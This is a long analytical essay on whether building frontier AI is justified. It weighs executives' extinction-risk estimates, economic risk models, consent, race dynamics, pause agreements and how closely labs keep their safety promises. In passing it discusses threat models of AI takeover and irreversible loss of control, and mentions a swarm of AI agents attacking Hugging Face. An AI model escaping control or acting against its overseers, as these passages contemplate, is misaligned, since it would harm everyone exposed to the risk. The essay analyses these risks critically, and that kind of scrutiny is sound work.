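People in the industry call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". In July 2023, Amodei told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but put the risk of them going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". On September 17, 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

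By June 2025, Musk had put the risk of AI destroying the world as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number on a podcast that year but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he thought a higher risk would make humanity more likely to unite against it. On July 30, 2026, Altman called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" and refused to give even a range, TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported.

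Two people with more specialised safety roles have been blunter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In November Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave "maybe 20 percent" odds that within a year AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. He thought that building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of an AI takeover about 50 percent (Wilkins, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, 2026).

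These figures are hard to compare. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive, while Hubinger meant extinction. Christiano's figure was for one year and Hubinger's for ten, while Amodei gave no period. Amodei's 25 percent presumably also includes the chance that developers choose badly, which the net value premise leaves out.

Even so, comparing the numbers with Jones's table is useful. With γ at 2 or 3, a 10 to 25 percent risk is too high to accept for wealth alone, even infinite wealth. If AI also doubled human lifespans, any risk in that range would be acceptable. On these assumptions, the case for taking risks of this size depends heavily on medical advances.

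### Forecast cures and actual results

Nobody has yet used AI to make people live much longer. AlphaFold and the cloning work with GPT-5 have helped researchers, but neither is a treatment. There are early signs of progress with drugs. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published a 12-week trial of rentosertib, a drug it designed with AI, in 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, while patients on a placebo lost some. This result justifies a larger trial, but it is still very far from curing most diseases.

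The larger benefits, including the cures that Amodei and Hassabis expect within about a decade, are still forecasts. Hassabis has also said that AI would let people start to colonise the galaxy in 2030 (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). Bostrom is very optimistic about what superintelligence could eventually do for medicine, but he doubts that systems just short of it would reduce death rates quickly. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

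Uncertainty about the benefits affects the calculation as much as uncertainty about the risk. In the illustrative example, waiting was the wrong choice when it would save 20 million lives but lose 31 million. If AI has only an even chance of delivering the cures, the expected loss from waiting falls to 15.5 million lives, and waiting becomes the right choice again. A company therefore can't dismiss extinction as speculative while treating cures that don't exist yet as certain.

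Cures that would arrive without frontier AI should not count in its favour. This makes narrow medical systems important even to someone who accepts Bostrom's approach. In his example, people become confident that other research will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

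### Deciding with guesses

The most common complaint about these calculations is that the probabilities are made up. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data supports them and that they make a wild claim sound scientific. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes a television interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, said that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess."

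The critics are right about the numbers, but that does not make frontier AI safe to build. A company that goes ahead is acting as though the risk is low enough, whether or not it gives a figure. Altman's "very low" might mean one in fifty, which is more than Jones's most cautious case would allow for fast growth, or one in a million, which is negligible by the standards of his table.

In Jones's simpler model with γ equal to 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Nobody can currently tell those two risks apart, so the model cannot establish that proceeding is safe. It is more useful for finding how low the risk would have to be to justify proceeding. Developers can then be asked for evidence that they have reached that level.

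### What people can and cannot reverse

People who delay AI can reverse that decision the next year, but extinction is permanent, and loss of control might be too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

The delay rule accounts for the size of such a loss, but not for the advantage of keeping a choice open while learning more. Bostrom includes this advantage in a model where developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer. Under the best policy in that model, developers don't fix a launch date, but launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. However, the tests he imagines can usually identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe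 from a 20 percent risk.

Delay also does irreversible harm, because people who die waiting for AI will never benefit from it. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison between building AI and playing Russian roulette.

A pause could also go wrong. Rivals might use it to overtake the developers that paused. Governments might exempt military projects, making AI development more secretive and more focused on weapons. Computer hardware could keep improving, making AI progress more sudden and dangerous when the pause ends. Governments might enforce a ban with oppressive surveillance, or never lift it. And people would face pandemics, wars and the dangers of existing AI for longer without better systems to help. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply much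 less to a short delay by one company than to a worldwide ban.

Future generations usually strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Jones found an apparent exception when AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, giving the distant future more weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI did not affect lifespans, but raised it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI doubled them, since every later generation would live longer too. This assumes that if people reject AI now, no later generation will get those longer lives. If people build a safer version 50 years later, nearly all future generations will get the same benefit at less risk.

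### Consent and who gets the benefits

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse surgery, but most people can't refuse superintelligence, and a few companies and governments would decide for everyone. Axios made a similar point with the example of an aircraft maker whose head of safety says there is a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of planes will end in catastrophe. Hardly anyone would board those planes, but people can't opt out of an AI catastrophe.

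*The Economics of p(doom)* raises the possibility that a few people with exceptionally low aversion to risk, including the risk of extinction, will decide whether to deploy transformative AI. Musk has said that he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility of a bad outcome because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." Other people may not want him to extend that attitude from his own life to theirs.

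Average benefits can hide large differences between people. Jones and Bostrom both conclude that poor people have more reason to accept the gamble, since they have more to gain from higher living standards. Bostrom adds that old and sick people have more reason to hurry. These conclusions hold only if the gains reach the people in question. Someone who faces the full risk of extinction but never gets the money or the medicine should accept no risk. Altman told TMZ that AI would not magically fix inequality, and named the concentration of wealth and power as one of his greatest concerns.

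People may also reject a gamble that is in their interest according to a model. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician aged 58, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears it could kill him before he reaches 65.

Supporters of faster AI development can reply that people do not all consent to delay either. A cancer patient who would have lived if AI had arrived sooner never agreed to wait. Since every policy affects people who oppose it, requiring everyone's consent would rule out both building and pausing. That is a good objection to giving each person a veto, but failing to provide a cure that nobody has invented is still different from creating a new danger to people who were not asked.

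This is why "the benefits exceed the risks" is a weaker claim than "the benefits justify imposing the risks." A doctor cannot secretly give a patient a new drug, even if the odds are excellent. When a risk affects everyone, even a perfect calculation of expected lives cannot make up for the lack of individual consent. Governments can partly make up for it by debating the risk openly, setting limits that the developer doesn't control, and making sure that the gains are shared.

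In September 2026, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause or stop AI development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). If he meant literally that no gamble is acceptable, even his "very low" odds of extinction would rule out building the technology. If he would accept some gambles, he has yet to say how much risk is too much, or who besides OpenAI should decide.

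## The argument that others will build it anyway

A company that cannot say how much risk is acceptable may still argue that its refusal would change little, because somebody else would build the same systems. Amodei relies partly on this when he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The argument requires both that others will build AI anyway and that the company's arrival would not add to the danger. A company that would add to the danger should stay out even if others will build AI, and being the most careful developer in the world is no reason to start if nobody else was going to.

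### Why one company's pause might achieve little

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wrote that the world would benefit from an option to slow or pause frontier AI. They did not think one company should do it alone. They wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It might also let the "least cautious" developers catch up (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

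Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each participant expects to gain by defecting. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the idea to the 2023 open letter that asked all AI companies to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

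One company can't stop the others from building frontier AI, but the companies could stop together if something made each of them keep to an agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because new technologies develop where there is profit and regulation changes what is profitable. The claim that others will build it anyway is therefore a prediction about what happens without an agreement or a law, so it can't be a reason for not seeking one.

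### The appeal to authoritarian rivals

Amodei also expects authoritarian states to keep building AI even if the democracies hold back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he fears that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that an AI system might work out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available data. He calls powerful AI in the wrong hands potentially "the ultimate tool of autocracy".

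Both examples involve an AI system that does what its owner wants. If developers lose control of a system, it hardly matters which country they were in. So competition from authoritarian rivals is a strong reason to build the technology first only if the winner can control what it has built, and hurrying makes that less likely. Someone who thinks tyranny is the main danger will accept more haste than someone who mainly fears loss of control, even if they agree on every fact about China.

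The argument also assumes that coming first matters a lot. If the runner-up has an equivalent system a few months later, the winner's advantage is brief. It would last longer if AI systems improved their successors so quickly that a small lead kept growing, and Amodei thinks that process has started.

### How close the rivals are

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with downloadable weights that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 about four months earlier. Maiwald and colleagues likewise expect open-weight models to trail the frontier by a few months. The gaps between the leading American companies may be even smaller. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month.

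These gaps support the claim that if one company withdrew, others would soon reach the same point. They provide much less evidence about what would happen if all the leaders slowed down, because followers rely on the leaders' work. They read the leaders' papers and learn from their results what is possible. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company four months behind would not necessarily progress as quickly without leaders to follow.

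The release of ChatGPT is evidence for both views. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of such a chatbot by a few months at most. But Google had also kept a conversational model, LaMDA, largely from the public, and it announced a competing product within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Google already had the technology, but it now wanted to sell it more urgently.

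A former employee thinks Anthropic has since had a similar effect on others. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving the company after nearly two years, partly because Zarkesh doubted that its existence had made the world better off. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese companies models to distil, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. Zarkesh does not estimate how large the effect is, and nobody has a good way to measure it, because that would require knowing how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

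The letter also says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each step is easier to defend if rivals are about to take it anyway. But a company that has taken several of these steps becomes one of the rivals that others cite to justify their own.

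### The race to the top

Anthropic's main argument for the better-hands premise is the "race to the top." Amodei says this means adopting good practices and letting something like market forces spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The company publishes its safety techniques, which rivals can use, and its analyses of risk, which help the public judge the whole industry.

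The pressure comes mostly through recruitment. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised.

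The mechanism is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can choose almost any employer in the industry. But the evidence is his own account. He doesn't name the practices, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may still not adopt it. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement of its views, Matuschak complained that the company never explained whether or why other laboratories would pay attention to published safety work.

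Published safety policies are the best evidence that other companies imitate Anthropic. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and other companies later. This order fits Amodei's theory, but government pressure could have produced much the same sequence. The British government asked companies to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write them. CA23, a mostly severe critic, thinks Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' practices.

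Companies can also copy each other's lower standards. In April 2025, OpenAI stated in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause makes sense for a company that believes others will build the technology anyway, because keeping a stricter standard alone costs sales and may not reduce total risk. It also lets the least careful competitor affect everyone's standards as much as the most careful one. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind costs too much.

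Labs may also need to trust a rival before they imitate it. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's example may do little to influence labs with which it has no cooperative relationship. A rival can easily see a safety announcement as marketing.

The last step in the race to the top is law, which can require every company to do what one does voluntarily. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, though its full lobbying record is more mixed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further and proposes that, as in aviation, outside testing be mandatory and the government be able to block dangerous models. Karpf doubts that voluntary practice can be trusted in the meantime. Banks tolerate supervisors working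 beside their staff because the state requires it, but evaluators whom a company invites in may end up hoping for a job there. He thinks they are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check its client Enron. If he is right, the earlier steps are useful mainly as a way to bring about such laws.

The central difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and both grow as it pulls further ahead. So examples of its influence on rivals can't settle the matter without an estimate of the acceleration that came with them. Amodei says the track record supports the strategy, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has pointed to costly decisions such as holding back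 Mythos and turning away firms under Chinese control. Those decisions are evidence of sincerity, but they don't measure how much faster other companies moved.

It is also unclear how far ahead a company has to be. Mowshowitz lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, including one about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that this could have been handled better, and he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep some of its influence, though nobody knows how much influence it would lose for a given loss of speed.

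### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The other argument for the better-hands premise is Anthropic's claim that safety researchers need frontier models. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Researchers did learn things from the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face that they couldn't have learned from any chatbot of 2022.

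This shows that safety researchers need access to capable models, but not that their employer has to build them, or build them first. Most of what the public knows about that attack comes from outsiders to whom OpenAI gave access. Amodei himself wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including to the training process. That would let people do safety research without working for the company that builds the models, at least if the access were real. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, which are among the more encouraging results on alignment training, used older Claude models.

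A company with its own model still has advantages. It can change the training and try again, it needs nobody's permission, and it can put a finding into a product within weeks. But a company with a capable model six months behind the leader's would still have most of these advantages, so they don't justify an effort to lead.

### George, the bandits and one more laboratory

The argument that someone else would do it anyway is much older than AI, and philosophers have examined it with simpler cases. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist with a doctorate, poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such work, but the colleague replies that it will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist without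 scruples who will advance the research faster.

If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer. In his view, a person's deepest commitments are not just one more consequence to weigh, and George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't responsible for what the keener chemist would do. The case shows that "someone worse will do it" may fail to justify an act even when it is true. It doesn't show that George must refuse, and a reader who cares only about how many people the weapons kill will think his scruples don't justify letting them be developed sooner.

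Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) deals with a different excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to notice. A hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that nobody would notice one bean. Glover replied that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole, since otherwise a hundred people could take a village's lunch without anyone having done wrong.

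An AI company might say that its effect on the speed of the race is too small to detect. Glover's bandit case is a good answer to that, because the companies together plainly do set the speed. It is a weaker answer to a company that is replaceable. If a bandit stays at home and a substitute eats the same beans, the village gains nothing, so the bandit would need some other reason to stay at home, such as setting an example for other bandits.

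By taking the laboratory's only vacancy, George would have kept the zealous candidate out. Anthropic's founders did not replace OpenAI. They added another frontier company while OpenAI and DeepMind continued. George's case would be comparable if he had opened a second weapons laboratory and run it more carefully while the zealous chemist worked at the first.

A new developer can still take resources from others, because good researchers, advanced chips and investors' money are all limited. An engineer who works at Anthropic, for example, is not working at OpenAI. But a successful newcomer also makes the field look more promising, which attracts more money. An individual researcher deciding whether to accept a job is closer to George's position than the company is, and can fairly ask who would take the job otherwise. The company has to show either that it displaces worse developers or that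 it improves them.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says he is not confident about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who does so takes on "an even greater responsibility" to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. By this reasoning, if George takes the job because the research will go on regardless, he should also campaign in his spare time to end it.

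### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models mathematically how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

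Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers its score to 0.5. The rival could match that score only by taking no precautions, and if the leader were any more careful, a rival that took none could win.

If a third team joins with a capability of 0.8, the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.1, which increases the risk of disaster from 60 to 90 percent. The newcomer raises the danger by being close behind, even though it doesn't win and need not be reckless by temperament.

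In the model, a number represents how hostile the teams are to each other. At full hostility, a rival's safe success is worth nothing to the loser, as in the example, and at half hostility it is worth half as much as winning. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

| Capabilities of the teams | Chance of disaster, full hostility | Chance of disaster, half hostility |
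|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9, 0.5 and a newcomer at 0.8 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.9, 0.5 and a newcomer at 1.2 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.9, 0.5 and a newcomer at 1.5 | 40% | 0% |

More competitors usually mean a smaller gap between the leading team and the second. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so at full hostility the average risk rises from 67 to 83 percent. A newcomer reduces the risk only if it gets far enough ahead to be careful, as in the last row. A company that joins the race and takes a narrow lead increases the risk, even if it wins.

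All the competitors in this model are equally conscientious. If the newcomer at 1.2 insisted on a safety level of 0.9, its score would be 0.3 and it would lose, so the result is a race to the bottom. The model leaves out imitation, customers who prefer safe products, and laws, all of which Amodei is counting on. It also assumes a single winner and a single moment of danger. Its percentages don't apply to the real world, but it does show that a better-hands argument needs either a large lead or some force that makes rivals more careful too.

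Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger tends to rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is only slightly ahead or behind has more reason to cut corners. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which laboratories normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", since a shared measure would help the companies agree on limits. In Armstrong's model, though, sharing this information without an agreement could make the race more dangerous.

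### When every developer accepts the argument

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that in that case it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI started that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI and set up a company they thought would be more careful. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI. A Chinese developer can use the same argument to justify building AI before American companies do.

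Felstead notes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be the most careful, and although several could be more careful than average, a company is badly placed to judge this about itself. Zarkesh, describing the pressure from the inside, writes that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it becomes to justify its own speed on grounds of safety. This gives Anthropic a reason to think poorly of its rivals, and in the race model, hostility makes the leader cut its precautions.

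If every developer accepts the argument that others will build frontier AI anyway, they will all build it. The premise then comes true partly because they believed it. Each developer can reason correctly from what the others are doing and still help produce a result that none of them wanted.

The fact that every developer can make this argument does not refute it. When everyone at a concert is standing, one person who sits down still can't see. But a developer who uses the argument honestly should want a way for all developers to slow down together, and should accept a fair one when it comes. Clark and Favaro wrote that they "expect" Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A conditional statement like this is the right form for such a commitment, although an expectation is weaker than a promise.

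CA23 argues that Anthropic's behaviour points to another plan, which is to race to the most capable AI the company thinks it can control, pause there to spend its lead on alignment research, and then carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else. This inference conflicts with Amodei's description of the race to the top. CA23 grants that lasting safety is very hard to achieve, that few people have any complete plan for it, and that commercial success brings political influence. It also argues that Anthropic's models are better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, and that the plan might even be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

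But that is a doubtful assumption for a company that exists because the risk is not negligible. The plan also depends on having a lead over rivals. With a lead of less than a month, Anthropic could do very little of the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. Stopping for longer would let the rivals it had raced to stay ahead of overtake it.

### Agreements as a way out

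A binding agreement would remove the reason for haste, since a developer that slowed down would know its competitors had to do the same. Felstead describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger to an agreed standard.

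American competition law may forbid companies from agreeing to pause together. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether they had a good reason. A company can pause alone with little legal risk, but this achieves little. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A safety defence may not help, since the Supreme Court rejected one from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires every developer to stop at defined thresholds, because the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

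Foreign rivals are harder to bind to a slowdown. A Chinese commentary from Fudan University interprets Clark and Favaro's proposal as requiring both the United States and China to take part. According to Fortune (2026), some experts favour something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Inspectors would have to ensure that nobody secretly used the slowdown to get ahead, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Amodei supports safety talks with China and has welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents, but he also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. Those controls protect the American lead, which gives the democracies room to slow down, but they may also make Chinese officials doubt that the offer is about safety.

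If China did not take part, an American law could slow frontier AI development only until Chinese developers caught up. That might take somewhat longer than today's gap of a few months suggests, because slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less to copy.

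## Whether the companies act as their warnings imply

A company that builds frontier AI only because others would build it less carefully should behave differently from one that simply wants to win. Critics say the difference is hard to see. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, these people saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

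In November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public statement against Anthropic and released it the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI as fast as possible. People who disagree that much about the danger can still agree that a company's conduct does not match its words, but they would want it to do very different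 things.

### What the warnings require

The companies' premises do not require any of them to stop alone. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called RogerDearnaley put the reasoning into numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If it drops out and the rival takes its place, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 points. So "if they believed their own warnings, they would quit" is a poor argument against a company that also believes others will carry on. (The percentages are only an illustration, and every company has a motive to give itself the higher one.)

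The premises do require at least four other things:

- The company should be candid about the odds, since the people who bear the risk can't judge whether the benefits justify it without knowing how large the company thinks it is.
- It should support binding limits on itself and its rivals, since "others will build it anyway" describes a problem that such limits could solve.
- It should say what would make it stop, since it may turn out that developers cannot steer AI as well as they hope.
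- It should be willing to lose ground commercially, since a company that never gives anything up for safety is no safer than its competitors.

### Candour about the odds

Some people at Anthropic are frank about the risk. The day after Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed this. He puts the chance at over 10 percent within a decade. He added, as Stanciuc reports, that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, the work he was in charge of.

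Amodei was more guarded. In a television interview that month, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares, posting as So8res, complains that Amodei changed the subject by insisting that Coxon had not been talking mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that interpretation almost immediately. Amodei came closest to an answer when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". A year earlier he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Viewers could not tell whether he had become more hopeful or meant the risk that remains if developers choose well.

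Amodei's writing has a similar problem. In January he wrote that the risks people now worry about might never materialise. thezvi accepted that progress might be slower than Amodei expects, but thought it unreasonable to suggest that the dangers might never appear even as capabilities advance. The remark is a reasonable hedge about timing, but it is misleading about superintelligence if Amodei's own estimate of disaster is anywhere near one in four.

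The other companies' leaders are no more forthcoming. Altman won't give even a range, and Hassabis declined to give a number on a podcast in 2025, though he called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Anthropic's August risk report rates the danger from misalignment as "low", but it covers models that already exist. An employee can agree with that rating and still think the next decade's models have a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, so the report doesn't give Anthropic's view of the whole risk.

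### Promises to stop

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. It removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the revised policy, Anthropic warned that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

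Under the new policy, Anthropic made a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders judged both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Outsiders can't check either judgement, and the leaders who make these judgements would have to stop their own work.

Kaplan's reason follows from the premise that others will build AI anyway, so the change does not contradict the company's argument. But Anthropic also had serious rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. Keeping the promise was easy while models were weak, and Anthropic dropped it as models approached the point where keeping it might have been expensive. That gives outsiders less reason to rely on Amodei's present assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz summarises, Amodei defended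 the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful to a company that doesn't know what dangers it will face, but a promise to stop is supposed to remove it.

In place of fixed commitments, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals with target dates. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for the company's rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The roadmap also sets a target date of January 15, 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Critics can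 check whether Anthropic meets these goals, but the company says they are not hard commitments, so missing one would not oblige it to stop training.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their promises conditional, OpenAI through its clause about less careful rivals. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger protection, but the February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If each company waits for the others, none of these documents guarantees that any of them will stop.

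The companies have not reliably kept their more straightforward promises either. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a four-year effort to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team behind the effort less than a year later. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing the safety documentation, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

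### Support for binding limits

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, first build AI above a specified level of capability.

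Amodei took up the idea in his September essay, which proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first bring in outside evaluators. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Anthropic carried out its part without waiting for the others, and Amodei writes that it has begun working with embedded evaluators.

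His November essay outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, and government agencies or organisations they license to test them. The strongest part, which Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. To limit how fast AI can build AI, Amodei also wants developers to have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals go much further than a company would need to go just to look responsible.

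Anthropic shared a weaker draft bill with a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked in October. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

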